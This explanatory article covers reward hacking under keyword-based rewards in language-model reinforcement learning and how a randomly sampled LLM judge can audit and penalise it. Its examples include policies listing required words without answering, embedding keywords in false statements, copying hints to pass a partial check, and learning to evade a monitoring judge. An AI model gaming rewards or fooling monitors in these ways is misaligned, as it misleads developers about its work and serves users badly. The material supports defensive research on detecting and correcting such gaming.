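# Checking keyword-based rewards with a sampled language-model judge

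## What is a keyword-based reward, and what does it mean to cross-check one?

A keyword-based reward is an automatic score for a language model's answer that depends on which words or strings the answer contains. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many answers and a scorer grades them. A few lines of code can do the grading with very little computing power, but an answer can contain every expected word and still be useless. To cross-check the score, the developer has a second language model grade a random sample of the same answers, and lowers the reward wherever the second model's grade is far below the keyword score.

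Suppose a shop is training a support model to answer questions about refunds. A customer asks whether she can still return a kettle. The shop expects a good answer to use five words: refund, receipt, days, card and policy. The keyword score, K, is the share of those words that the answer contains. One answer reads, "Yes. Send us a photo of the receipt within 30 days and the refund goes back to the card you paid with." It has four of the five words, so K = 0.8. Another reads, "Refund policy: receipt, days, card." It has all five, so K = 1.0, but it doesn't help the customer.

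### How training turns a score into behaviour

The model being trained is usually called the policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as a loop. The policy writes responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a number, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The loop then repeats with new prompts. The objective usually also includes a term that keeps the policy close to the model it started as, partly to keep its language fluent.

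Clay and colleagues tested one of the simplest possible keyword rewards. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation anywhere in the output, and penalised length to discourage rambling. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. An all-or-nothing reward can only reinforce what the policy already writes occasionally. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, training could also instil behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. The shop's keyword score also gives partial credit, since three words earn more than two, so training could lead a policy to the bare word list in small steps, even if no early answer looks like one.

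Whether training should encourage an answer that scores 0.8 depends on what else the policy could have written. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, gives typical sizes of 16 responses per question and 32 questions per training step. By late 2025, GRPO was common enough for *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) to call it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning.

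The quantity that matters in GRPO is the advantage, which is how far a response's reward lies above or below the average of its group. Suppose the support model writes four answers about the kettle, and the keyword score is the whole reward:

| Answer | Expected words | K | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Refund policy: receipt, days, card." | 5 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| "Yes. Send us a photo of the receipt within 30 days and the refund goes back to the card you paid with." | 4 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
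| "Our refund policy is on the website. Keep your receipt." | 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| "A refund can take some days." | 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The group average is 0.7. Training makes the top two answers more likely and the bottom two less likely, and it pushes the bare word list three times as hard as the answer that would help. Many versions of GRPO, including the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Here that is about 0.22, so the advantages become roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, with the same order and proportions as before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse both forms in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* because the division changes how a correction to one reward affects the rest of the group.

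Comparing rewards within a group affects any cross-check in two ways. First, when all rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) explains. A group of four bare word lists, each with K = 1.0, would therefore provide no training signal. Second, changing one reward shifts the average against which every answer is compared. If the bare list's reward dropped from 1.0 to 0.2, the group average would drop to 0.5, and the useful answer's advantage would rise from +0.1 to +0.3 even though its own reward stayed the same.

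### What counts as a keyword score

Several kinds of check go under this heading, and they differ in how much a response must get right to pass.

A word list, like the shop's, is used to count how many expected words occur in the response. A regular expression is a pattern that matches a family of strings. The shop could write one that accepts "14 days" or "30 days" but rejects "days" without a number in front of it. Exact-answer matching compares the response, or a marked-off part of it, with a reference answer. A format check tests only the shape of the output, such as whether it is valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring tools that the company is now retiring, describes a string check that covers two of these cases. One setting returns 1 only if the response equals the reference, and another returns 1 if the response contains it.

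An exact match with the correct answer is much stronger evidence of success than the presence of certain keywords. The policy can rarely produce the right final number for a hard maths problem without solving it, so an exact match is decent evidence of success. *DeepSeek-R1* used such a check for maths, together with a format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. But a response can include the words "refund" and "receipt" in a true sentence, in a false one, or in a list of words that forms no sentence.

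Strict matching has the opposite weakness, because it rejects acceptable answers. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) scores a model on the fraction of fields it extracts correctly from military press releases about Afghanistan. A model that wrote the province as "paktia" lost credit because the reference had "paktya", a variant spelling found in 197 of the 4,822 records. The remedy was a table of aliases. Most keyword scores in real use accumulate similar patches.

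A keyword score can also be one term in a sum. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that adds points for refusing or answering to a term for keyword coverage, measured against a reference solution. A square root in that term gives weak matches partial credit, and a factor of 3.0 brings the term up to the scale of the other points.

Developers have good reasons to use fixed checks such as keyword matching. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for its training software, recommends them wherever they suffice because they are faster, cheaper and more stable at scale than a model that grades. A fixed check also gives the same response the same score every time, and anyone who doubts a score can read the rule and recompute it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports keeping learned reward models (networks trained to predict a quality score) out of the reasoning tasks because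 policies had exploited such models during large-scale training. This is a reason to avoid replacing the keyword score with a second language model, but it applies less to using that model for spot checks while the fixed rule still supplies most of the reward.

Training with rewards of this kind also makes models better at following the instructions being checked. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on instructions such as including given words or staying under a set number of sentences, each verified by a short function. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, and from 79.3 to 95.4 on its keyword category. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates general chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained this way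 tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, and they suggested adding a second reward for overall quality.

### The judge, the audit and the gap

A judge is a language model instructed to score whether a response does the task. In NVIDIA's software, the judge runs after the policy has finished writing. It receives the task and the response, and a small program turns its verdict into a number. The judge and the policy have separate roles, but the tutorial's walkthrough uses the same model for both to save effort. The judge score, J, must be on the same 0 to 1 scale as the keyword score before the two can be compared. If the judge rates from 0 to 10, its scores are divided by ten, because capping them at 1 would turn both a 3 and a 9 into 1.

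For the kettle question, suppose the judge gives the useful answer J = 0.8, deducting a little because it leaves out how long the payment takes, and gives the bare word list J = 0.2.

Judges cost money and time, and the same judge may score the same response differently on a second run. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for another training toolkit, says the cost grows with the number of responses and advises running cheap checks first so that many responses never reach the judge. A judge's reply may also be unreadable. OpenAI's tool records a non-numeric reply as 0, whereas NVIDIA's example gives an unclear verdict 0.5. In a cross-check, an unreadable reply recorded as 0 would look like strong disagreement with any high keyword score.

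An audit is one check, by a judge or some stronger test, of a response that already has its automatic score. The gap is the keyword score minus the judge score, K − J. The useful answer has a gap of 0, and the bare word list has a gap of 0.8.

A false accept is a response that the automatic score rewards although it fails the task. The gap is only evidence of a false accept, because a mistaken judge can produce a large gap on a good answer or a small one on a bad answer. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes it as a model exploiting flaws in the training set-up to get high reward without meeting the human intent behind the task. A single false accept may be an accident, but if false accepts become more frequent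 during training while the average keyword score rises, the policy is reward hacking.

The keyword score grades every response. A random draw then selects some of them for audit, and the share selected is the audit rate, p. If the gap between an audited response's keyword score and the judge's score exceeds a set threshold, say 0.5, the program flags the response and subtracts a penalty, F, from its reward. All other responses keep their keyword scores. If a policy cannot influence the draw, it should earn less on average from bare word lists than from real answers, even though the judge scores only a fraction of either. For this to work, the audits must be frequent enough, the penalty large enough and the judge right often enough. If one of these fails completely, the others cannot make up for it.

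### Where the evidence comes from

No published experiment appears to combine a keyword reward, a judge that checks a random sample and a penalty for disagreement. The direct evidence concerns keyword rewards alone. It includes the results of Pyatkin and colleagues and *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which rewarded a model for naming emotion words that matched a reference. The model drifted towards long lists of emotion words, and *AffectGPT-RL* addressed this with a length penalty, without a judge.

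The experiments closest in structure to this kind of cross-check audit a weak test with a stronger one. Li and colleagues trained models on programming problems and arithmetic puzzles with a weak test that the models could trick, and ran a reliable test on 33% of the passing responses in one environment and 28% in the other. They use "hack" for a false accept, a response that passes the weak test but fails the reliable one. The weak check in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) is even more like a keyword score. The model had to translate six digits into a twelve-character string by a fixed rule, but the reward depended only on the last two characters, so a response with the right ending got the same reward as a fully correct one. In both papers, the researchers knew for certain which responses were correct, so their results show roughly what sampling can do when the auditor is right. A language-model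 judge doesn't provide that certainty.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, audited a learned reward model instead of a test. They define "rent" as the reward model's score minus a trusted reward, once both are on a common scale, which is the same quantity as the gap. They varied the audit probability and the fine independently, and their findings on that trade-off are the closest we have to measurements for choosing p and F. Two differences make it hard to reuse their numbers directly. In their design, an audited response receives the trusted reward, minus any fine, in place of the reward model's score. A learned reward model also has different weaknesses from a word list. One of theirs rewarded confident invented details, which no list of five words would do.

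The remaining evidence comes from judges that grade every eligible response. Wong and colleagues penalised responses that a judge classed as reward hacking, and found that policies can learn to evade the judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cross-check used in training, with an audit rate of 100% among passing responses. A judge examined the code submissions that had passed their tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received zero reward. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks and a language-model check in one reward for following instructions. Removing the language-model check lowered scores on two tests of instruction following, from 84.5% to 74.7% on IFEval and from 72.0% to 59.0% on CFBench. So a model's verdict can add information that code checks miss, at least when it covers every response and counts directly towards the reward.

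## Why are keyword scores gamed, and why can the score itself not show it?

A keyword score checks for words that usually appear in good answers. People who explain a refund policy tend to use words such as "receipt" and "days", so in ordinary text those words are a fair sign of an explanation. Training weakens that link because it rewards the model for using the words whether or not it explains the refund policy.

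### Getting the words without giving the answer

The crudest way to game a keyword score is to list the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model they trained on checkable instructions. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut the price of its pots to make the most profit. It also required the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", at least five uses of "interview", at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. The output repeats those five words over and over in bold and contains no arithmetic.

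The problem affected more than one output. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the prompts without the added instructions. It rated the model's responses from before training higher than those from after.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the same effect in five set-ups, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the automatic checks raised the share of prompts whose instructions were met from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a ten-point scale, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. For example, when one user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model put the marker before each term but defined none of them.

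A hard instruction leaves less room for content, so some loss of quality may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, and nobody could write a good one. But Yoon and colleagues also looked at prompts where the response met the instructions both before and after training. Quality fell by 1.26 points there too, although the earlier responses show that the model could follow the instructions without that loss. One prompt asked for an explanation of some code, with no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the model gave a decent explanation that obeyed the rule, but afterwards its whole answer was the word "config".

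Some leading models give similar answers. When told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Its quality rating was 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the same question without the instruction. Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model met more instructions but gave lower-quality answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline the instruction checks caused.

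A model can also game a keyword score by naming many candidates so that one of them matches. In *AffectGPT-RL*, the model names the emotions in a video clip without a fixed list of words to choose from. The reward program first merges different forms of a word, then synonyms, then words that share a category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related emotions. It then compares the merged answer with the merged reference. A wrong guess from a new category lowers the score, but another synonym does not, and each extra word is another chance to match, which explains why the model drifts towards long lists.

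The length penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows. The researchers tried three versions. In the table, n is the number of emotion words in the answer and m is the number in the reference. Each factor applies only when n is larger than m.

| Length penalty | Factor for 9 words against 3 | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |
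| m / n | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| log m / log n | 0.50 | 68.05 |

All three versions stopped the overlong lists, but the harshest, in the first penalty row, made the reward deteriorate during training. Runs of the same version differed by up to about 0.3 points, so the ranking among the three is uncertain. The first row matters more for a cross-check, because the model with the unwanted lists scored highest on a benchmark that used the same matching rule as the reward. The researchers found the problem by looking at the outputs.

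A length penalty works for this task because a good answer is short. It would not stop the support model from producing a bare word list, which is shorter than a useful answer.

Patches of this kind can also lead to new forms of gaming. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique other models' answers. At first, its reward depended on how many points from a human critique it covered. The model wrote far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized superfluous points. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critique, so they added an instruction to check for repetition. A language model did the matching here, which suggests that the weakness comes from rewarding matches and is not confined to literal string comparison.

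A response can also use the expected words in a false statement. The support model could write, "We have no refund policy for kettles, so neither your receipt nor your card will help, however few days have passed." This contains all five words, so K = 1.0, but it misinforms the customer. A false answer is harder to spot than a bare list of the words because it reads like normal prose. A reader or judge needs to know the shop's actual policy to catch it.

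A milder version of this error occurs even without any training. In a small open testbed built on grade-school maths problems, one scoring rule gave credit if the correct number appeared anywhere in the response. It accepted 192 of 500 responses from a model with half a billion parameters, but in 57 of those the correct number appeared in the working and the final answer was wrong.

The same testbed shows how a model can learn a format while its answers get worse. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the model put an answer inside designated tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Almost all of the format gain came in the first 20 steps. When the reward combined accuracy and format, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both improved. These are single runs of a small model, so the exact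 figures may not carry over.

Sometimes the checked part of a response stays right while the rest gets worse. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a case, in which a model explained its reasoning and then labelled a post as breaking a rule or not. The reward depended only on the label, and the explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, with some becoming meaningless.

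These cases share no warning sign. The emotion lists grew longer while the moderation explanations grew shorter, so anyone setting an alarm based on length would need to know in advance whether gaming the score would make the outputs longer or shorter.

### Good answers in other words

Keyword scoring can also reject good answers, and not only because of variant spellings such as "paktia". The support model might write, "Yes. Bring proof of purchase within a month and you'll get your money back." This would help the customer, but K = 0 because it contains none of the five words. In a group with higher-scoring answers, training makes this response less likely. In the maths testbed, a rule that accepted only answers inside the designated tags missed 96 of 140 correct ones.

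Accepting more wordings reduces this error but can make gaming easier. The synonym rule in *AffectGPT-RL* is meant to give a model credit for writing "joyful" when the reference has "happy", but it also let the model add extra synonyms without penalty. The shop would face the same trade-off if it added "money back" and "proof of purchase" to its list.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

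In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin work out the conditions under which training favours the bare list over a useful answer with the same score. They study a check that either accepts or rejects each response, as a keyword score does if the shop accepts everything with K of at least 0.8. They also assume that the check accepts every correct response, to isolate the effect of false accepts.

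Let A be the share of all responses that the check accepts, and s the share of accepted responses that are false accepts. The share of all responses that are correct is then

C = A(1 − s).

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%. Correctness falls from 48% to 40%, but the training chart shows a 20-point improvement because the average reward equals the acceptance rate.

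At any moment, correctness is falling if

A × (growth rate of s) > (1 − s) × (growth rate of A).

The left side is the correctness lost as false accepts make up more of the accepted responses. The right side is the correctness gained as the policy gets more responses accepted. The false-accept share can therefore grow for a while without a net loss of correctness, as long as acceptance grows fast enough to offset it.

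In the idealised training that Moya, Thornley and Lin analyse, the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest, so acceptance rises whenever they move. Correctness can change only when the parameters move, so whenever correctness falls, acceptance rises and the reward rises with it. This relationship is looser in real training, which takes noisy, finite steps.

What makes the false-accept share grow? The answer depends on how changes that favour one kind of response affect the others, since all of them come from the same parameters. For each kind, there is a direction in which to move the parameters that makes it more likely fastest. Call these directions g for correct responses, b for false accepts and n for rejected responses. The odds of a false accept against a correct response, on a logarithmic scale, then grow at the rate

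A(1 − A) × [(b − g)·(g − n) + s‖b − g‖²].

The false-accept share grows whenever the sum in square brackets is positive. Moya, Thornley and Lin call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. The direction g − n favours correct responses over rejected ones, and b − g favours false accepts over correct responses. Their product is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. In the refund example, rejected answers mostly lack the expected words, so training that moves away from them makes those words more likely. This could favour the bare list, which contains little else, even more than the useful answer. But if the rejected answers were mostly sentence fragments, moving away from them would favour full sentences, and leakage could be negative.

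The second term, the hack bias, is the false-accept share multiplied by the squared distance between directions b and g, so it can't be negative. It arises because false accepts contribute to the training signal in proportion to how often the policy produces them. If b and g stay the same, more false accepts increase the hack bias, which in turn produces more false accepts. In practice b and g change during training, so this feedback loop may stall or reverse.

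The simplest case has one prompt, one response of each kind and a separate adjustable parameter for each response. The formula then reduces to a comparison of the two accepted responses, and training increases the lead of whichever is already more common. If the support model initially writes the bare list more often than the useful answer, training widens that difference, even though both get the same reward.

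Moya, Thornley and Lin then tested the formula in a simulated task with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. Every run started with two-thirds of responses accepted. When false accepts made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers also kept the starting share at 30% and changed only what the rejected responses looked like, which changed the leakage term. Correctness fell early when leakage was positive, fell later when it was mildly negative, and did not fall when it was strongly negative. So a developer can't tell how a keyword score will behave in training by looking only at the answers it accepts.

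A real keyword list also rejects some correct answers that use other words, though this analysis assumes it doesn't. Total correctness therefore includes correct responses that the check rejects. If training makes those responses rarer fast enough, total correctness can fall even while accepted responses get better.

### Why the training record cannot reveal false accepts

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that no method can guarantee detecting a gamed keyword score from the training record alone. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

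The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every response that the check accepts is correct, while in the second, some are false accepts. The check, the starting policy, the prompts and all random choices during training are the same in both.

At the first step, the policy therefore writes the same response in both worlds, the check gives it the same reward, and the training program makes the same update. The next step starts from identical policies, so the same argument applies throughout the run, and the two records are identical. An alarm that depends only on the record must sound in both worlds or in neither. If it sounds, it is a false alarm in the first world, and if it doesn't, it misses the false accepts in the second. More data from the same check doesn't help, and neither does adding randomness to the alarm, because its detection rate in the second world still equals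 its false-alarm rate in the first.

The proof also covers the case where the developer already knows that some accepted responses are wrong and only wants to find out which ones. It now uses two worlds with opposite labels, so every accepted response that is correct in one is a false accept in the other. The records are again identical, so any guess about a particular response is right in one world and wrong in the other. Any method of guessing therefore has at least a one-half chance of being wrong in at least one of the worlds.

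Because of the same swap, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce false accepts without also reducing correct answers. A training adjustment that makes false accepts rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other.

A common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started as, has the same limitation. It limits how far the policy moves but contains no information about which accepted responses are correct. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a weak penalty raised the share of prompts whose instructions it met from 22.2% to 41.4%, but its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16. A penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left the share at 23.0%, removing nearly all of the improvement.

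Anyone who reads the response "Refund policy: receipt, days, card." in the record can tell that it doesn't help, but only because they know what a customer who asks about a kettle wants to know, which isn't in the record. This is consistent with the proof. Moya, Thornley and Lin allow that knowledge connecting the content of a response to its correctness can rule out one of the two worlds, and then their argument no longer applies. A judge can supply such knowledge. The result is therefore a reason to look for evidence outside the keyword score, but it doesn't show how good a judge's evidence is.

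Another automatic measure can add evidence, but training on it may expose it to gaming too. To favour natural answers, Yoon and colleagues tried adding a bonus for responses to which the original model would assign a high likelihood given only the user's request, without the added instructions. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy for a language model to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or pieces of words), and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Limiting the bonus to a middle range of likelihood worked much better. Across the five set-ups, it raised the share of prompts whose instructions were met to 34.6% and kept average quality at 4.59, slightly above its level before training.

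### A check that read only two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin also ran an experiment in which a language model could game a partial check. The task was the digit translation mentioned earlier, and the reward depended only on the last two of twelve digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the correct two digits but had an error in the first ten. A model that copied the hint got the full reward for a wrong answer.

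The researchers used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong final digit, so it could already both solve the task and cheat. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in each complete run, and repeated the run five times.

Ordinary GRPO taught the model to cheat almost every time. Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs and in five more from a different mixture of examples. Because the researchers had taught the model to copy hints, the experiment shows that training can amplify existing gaming, but not how a policy discovers it.

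In other runs, the researchers audited a random share of the accepted responses to check whether the full answer was correct. They used the false accepts they found to estimate the direction of parameter change that would make such responses more likely, and subtracted that direction from the training update. When they audited only a quarter of accepted responses, they gave each false accept they found four times the weight to account for those they had missed. They also removed the part of the correction that would have changed the acceptance rate.

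| Model | Accepted | Correct | False accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The four trained models have acceptance rates within 0.6 points of each other, so someone who saw only those rates could not tell the model that was right 2.2% of the time from the one that was right 97.2% of the time.

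Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing, and achieved about 97% of the gain in correctness. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, but this is probably noise, because results varied by several points between runs. A simpler correction, without the step that protects the acceptance rate, improved more slowly but did about as well by the end (98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter).

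These results are encouraging for sampling, but they can't be used to set the penalty in a keyword cross-check. The correction changed the parameter update directly, whereas the cross-check lowers a flagged response's reward. The model was also already able to solve the task, so the correction only had to discourage copying.

The weighting scheme also relies on labels without systematic errors. These audits were always right because a program compared all twelve digits with the known answer, but a judge has no answer key for the kettle question.

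## How does a sampled judge change the reward, step by step?

The check runs after the policy has finished a group of answers and before the training program updates its parameters. For the shop's support model, with an audit rate of 10% and a flag threshold of 0.5, the program would work through these steps:

1. Let the policy write its responses, then compute K for each one.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each response, and select the response for audit if the number is below p.
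3. Send the judge the customer's question, the selected response and the shop's refund policy, but not K or the keyword list.
4. Convert the judge's rating to the 0 to 1 scale, which gives J.
5. Subtract J from K to get the gap.
6. Flag the response if the gap exceeds 0.5.
7. Change the reward of a flagged response, and leave every other reward at K.
8. Record the audit, whether or not it led to a flag.

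In pseudocode, with a subtracted penalty F as the change in step 7:

```
for each response in the group:
    K = keyword_score(response)
    reward = K
    if random() < p:
        J = rescale(judge(question, response, refund_policy))
        gap = K - J
        if gap > 0.5:
            reward = K - F
        record(response, K, J, gap, reward)
update the policy with the group's rewards
```

The draw happens after the policy writes its answer, so that the policy cannot predict from the prompt whether an audit will follow. If the shop always audited answers about kettles and never those about toasters, the policy could learn to write real answers only for kettles.

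The judge's prompt leaves out K because including a keyword score of 1.0 may make the judge's rating more generous, and J would then be weaker evidence. The judge's instructions matter for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues used a rating prompt that calls for a score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the response conforms to the constraints. If the shop kept that last criterion and supplied its keyword list, the judge would partly recount words already counted in K.

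The record should also include audits that raise no flag, because they are needed to calculate the share of audits that lead to one. Hugging Face's toolkit has ready-made parts for much of this procedure, including a judge, a gate that returns zero below a threshold and a way to log each scorer separately. It has none for auditing at random or comparing two scores, so the developer would have to write those. The toolkit also keeps each scorer's most recent score, so a log entry for an unaudited response could show the J of an earlier response unless the program records that no audit took place.

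### Choosing the judge's scale

A judge can give a yes-or-no verdict or a rating. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked every response against a list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met.

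Coarse verdicts make identical rewards more likely. With three equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only four rewards, so some of the eight responses in a group must tie. Zhang and colleagues measured ties as the share of response pairs with the same reward. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. Training can't favour either response in a tied pair. Compared with true-or-false verdicts, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight set-ups and produced better test results in 10 of 16 comparisons.

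However, the ratings were not more accurate. In all four set-ups with the stronger of the two judges, they agreed less often with the majority verdict of three larger models. They were more repeatable in seven of eight set-ups. Their main benefit for training seems to have been separating responses that a yes-or-no verdict treats as equal.

In a sampled check, most rewards still come from the keyword score, so ties in J have less effect on training. However, a coarse scale distorts the gap between K and J. For example, the answer "Our refund policy is on the website. Keep your receipt." has K = 0.6. A judge with a ten-point scale might give it J = 0.3 for being slightly useful, so the gap would be 0.3 and there would be no flag. A yes-or-no judge would probably give it J = 0, which would make the gap 0.6, and the program would treat a weak answer like a bare word list.

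Zhang and colleagues also found that asking the judge about all criteria in one call was cheaper than making one call per criterion, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight set-ups and made the smaller judge more lenient. Asking for the verdict before the written critique produced the best model after training in 12 of 16 comparisons. One explanation they suggest is that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

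The program should convert ratings from 1 to 10 to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so that the lowest rating becomes 0. If the judge rarely gives ratings above 7, excellent answers will still show a gap between the keyword reward and the converted rating. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one set of reference responses with every reward model, then expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below that model's average on the set.

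They also set their tolerance from data by measuring the difference between the two scores on outputs from before reinforcement learning, and penalized only differences above the 90th percentile. The shop could do the same with its own starting model instead of guessing a threshold of 0.5.

### When the judge's score is higher

The program flags a response only when K is well above J, because reward hacking produces that pattern. When J is well above K, it usually means that a good answer didn't use the keywords. For example, the answer about bringing proof of purchase has K = 0, but the judge might give it 0.8. If the program penalised large gaps in either direction, it would lower the reward of an answer that the keyword score already undervalues.

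The program could instead raise the answer's reward to J, but with 10% of responses audited, the answer's expected reward would only be 0.08. The policy could then also earn reward by getting a high score from the judge without using any keywords. It is usually better to leave the reward alone and use the record to repair the word list. Adding "money back" and "proof of purchase" changes the score of every later response that uses them, whether or not it is audited.

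Wang and colleagues corrected audited scores both up and down, but added a penalty only when the original score was too high. This approach is safer when the audit provides a trusted reward than when it provides one judge's opinion.

### Five ways to treat a flagged response

The bare word list earns 1.0 from the keyword score and the useful answer earns 0.8, so the list starts 0.2 ahead. The check must take at least that much more from the list, on average. Suppose a flag costs the list an amount L and the useful answer an amount M. The useful answer earns more on average when

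p × (rL − fM) > 0.2.

Here r is the catch rate, the probability that the judge flags an audited word list, and f is the false-flag rate, the probability that it flags an audited useful answer. When the program doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the difference between two advantages equals the difference between the two rewards, so this comparison also shows which answer training favours on average.

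**Replacing K with J** lowers a flagged list's reward from 1.0 to 0.2, so L = 0.8. If the judge never makes mistakes, the list's expected reward is 1 − 0.8p, which is below the useful answer's 0.8 only when the audit rate p exceeds 0.25. If r = 0.9, f = 0.05, and a wrongly flagged useful answer has J = 0.2, p must exceed about 0.29.

If the developer **subtracts a penalty** F from the reward of a flagged answer, L and M both equal F, and F can be as large as the developer likes. With r = 0.9, f = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the condition becomes 0.1 × 0.85 × F > 0.2, so F must exceed about 2.35. At that value, a flagged list would have a reward of about −1.35. Some reward programs raise negative scores to zero, which would limit the list's loss to 1.0 and make the penalty too small at this audit rate.

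The penalty can multiply a flagged score by a number below 1. Halving lowers a flagged word list's score by 0.5 and a flagged useful answer's score by 0.4, so it deters word lists only if the audit rate p exceeds about 0.47. Multiplying by zero lowers the scores by 1.0 and 0.8, which still requires p above about 0.23. No multiplier between 0 and 1 can therefore deter word lists at p = 0.1.

**Dropping the response from training** leaves it with no reward, but every list that stays in training still earns 1.0. The other answers benefit because the group average no longer includes the list's high score. In the group of four answers about the kettle, dropping the list lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the useful answer's advantage from +0.1 to +0.2. With a perfect judge, training would reinforce the useful answer more than the list on average once p exceeds 0.5. It would reinforce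 the list less often but never penalize it.

**Requiring both scorers to agree** means the program keeps the keyword score only if the judge also accepts the response, and otherwise gives zero. If unaudited responses keep their keyword score K, the calculation for the list is the same as for multiplying by zero, so p must again exceed about 0.23. The program could instead give unaudited responses zero, but at p = 0.1 about 66% of groups of four would contain no audited response. Every reward in those groups would be zero, so they would provide no training signal.

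The table gives the expected rewards at p = 0.1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05:

| Treatment after a flag | Word list | Useful answer | Useful answer earns more when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace K with J | 0.928 | 0.797 | p > 0.29 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.910 | 0.795 | p > 0.24 |
| Subtract 2.5 | 0.775 | 0.788 | p > 0.09 |
| Halve K | 0.955 | 0.798 | p > 0.47 |
| Set to zero, or require agreement | 0.910 | 0.796 | p > 0.23 |
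| Drop (reward if kept) | 1.000 | 0.800 | never |

At an audit rate of 10%, only subtraction can reverse the order, because the other treatments can remove no more than the reward the list received. A larger penalty might partly make up for infrequent audits, but it would also fall on good answers that the judge wrongly flags.

These thresholds depend heavily on the 0.2 difference in keyword scores. If the best answer the policy can write contains only three of the five words, the difference is 0.4. Replacing the score with a perfect judge's then requires p above 0.5, and a subtracted penalty at p = 0.1 must exceed about 4.7 with the same error rates. A better word list lowers both thresholds because real answers score closer to an answer that only lists the words.

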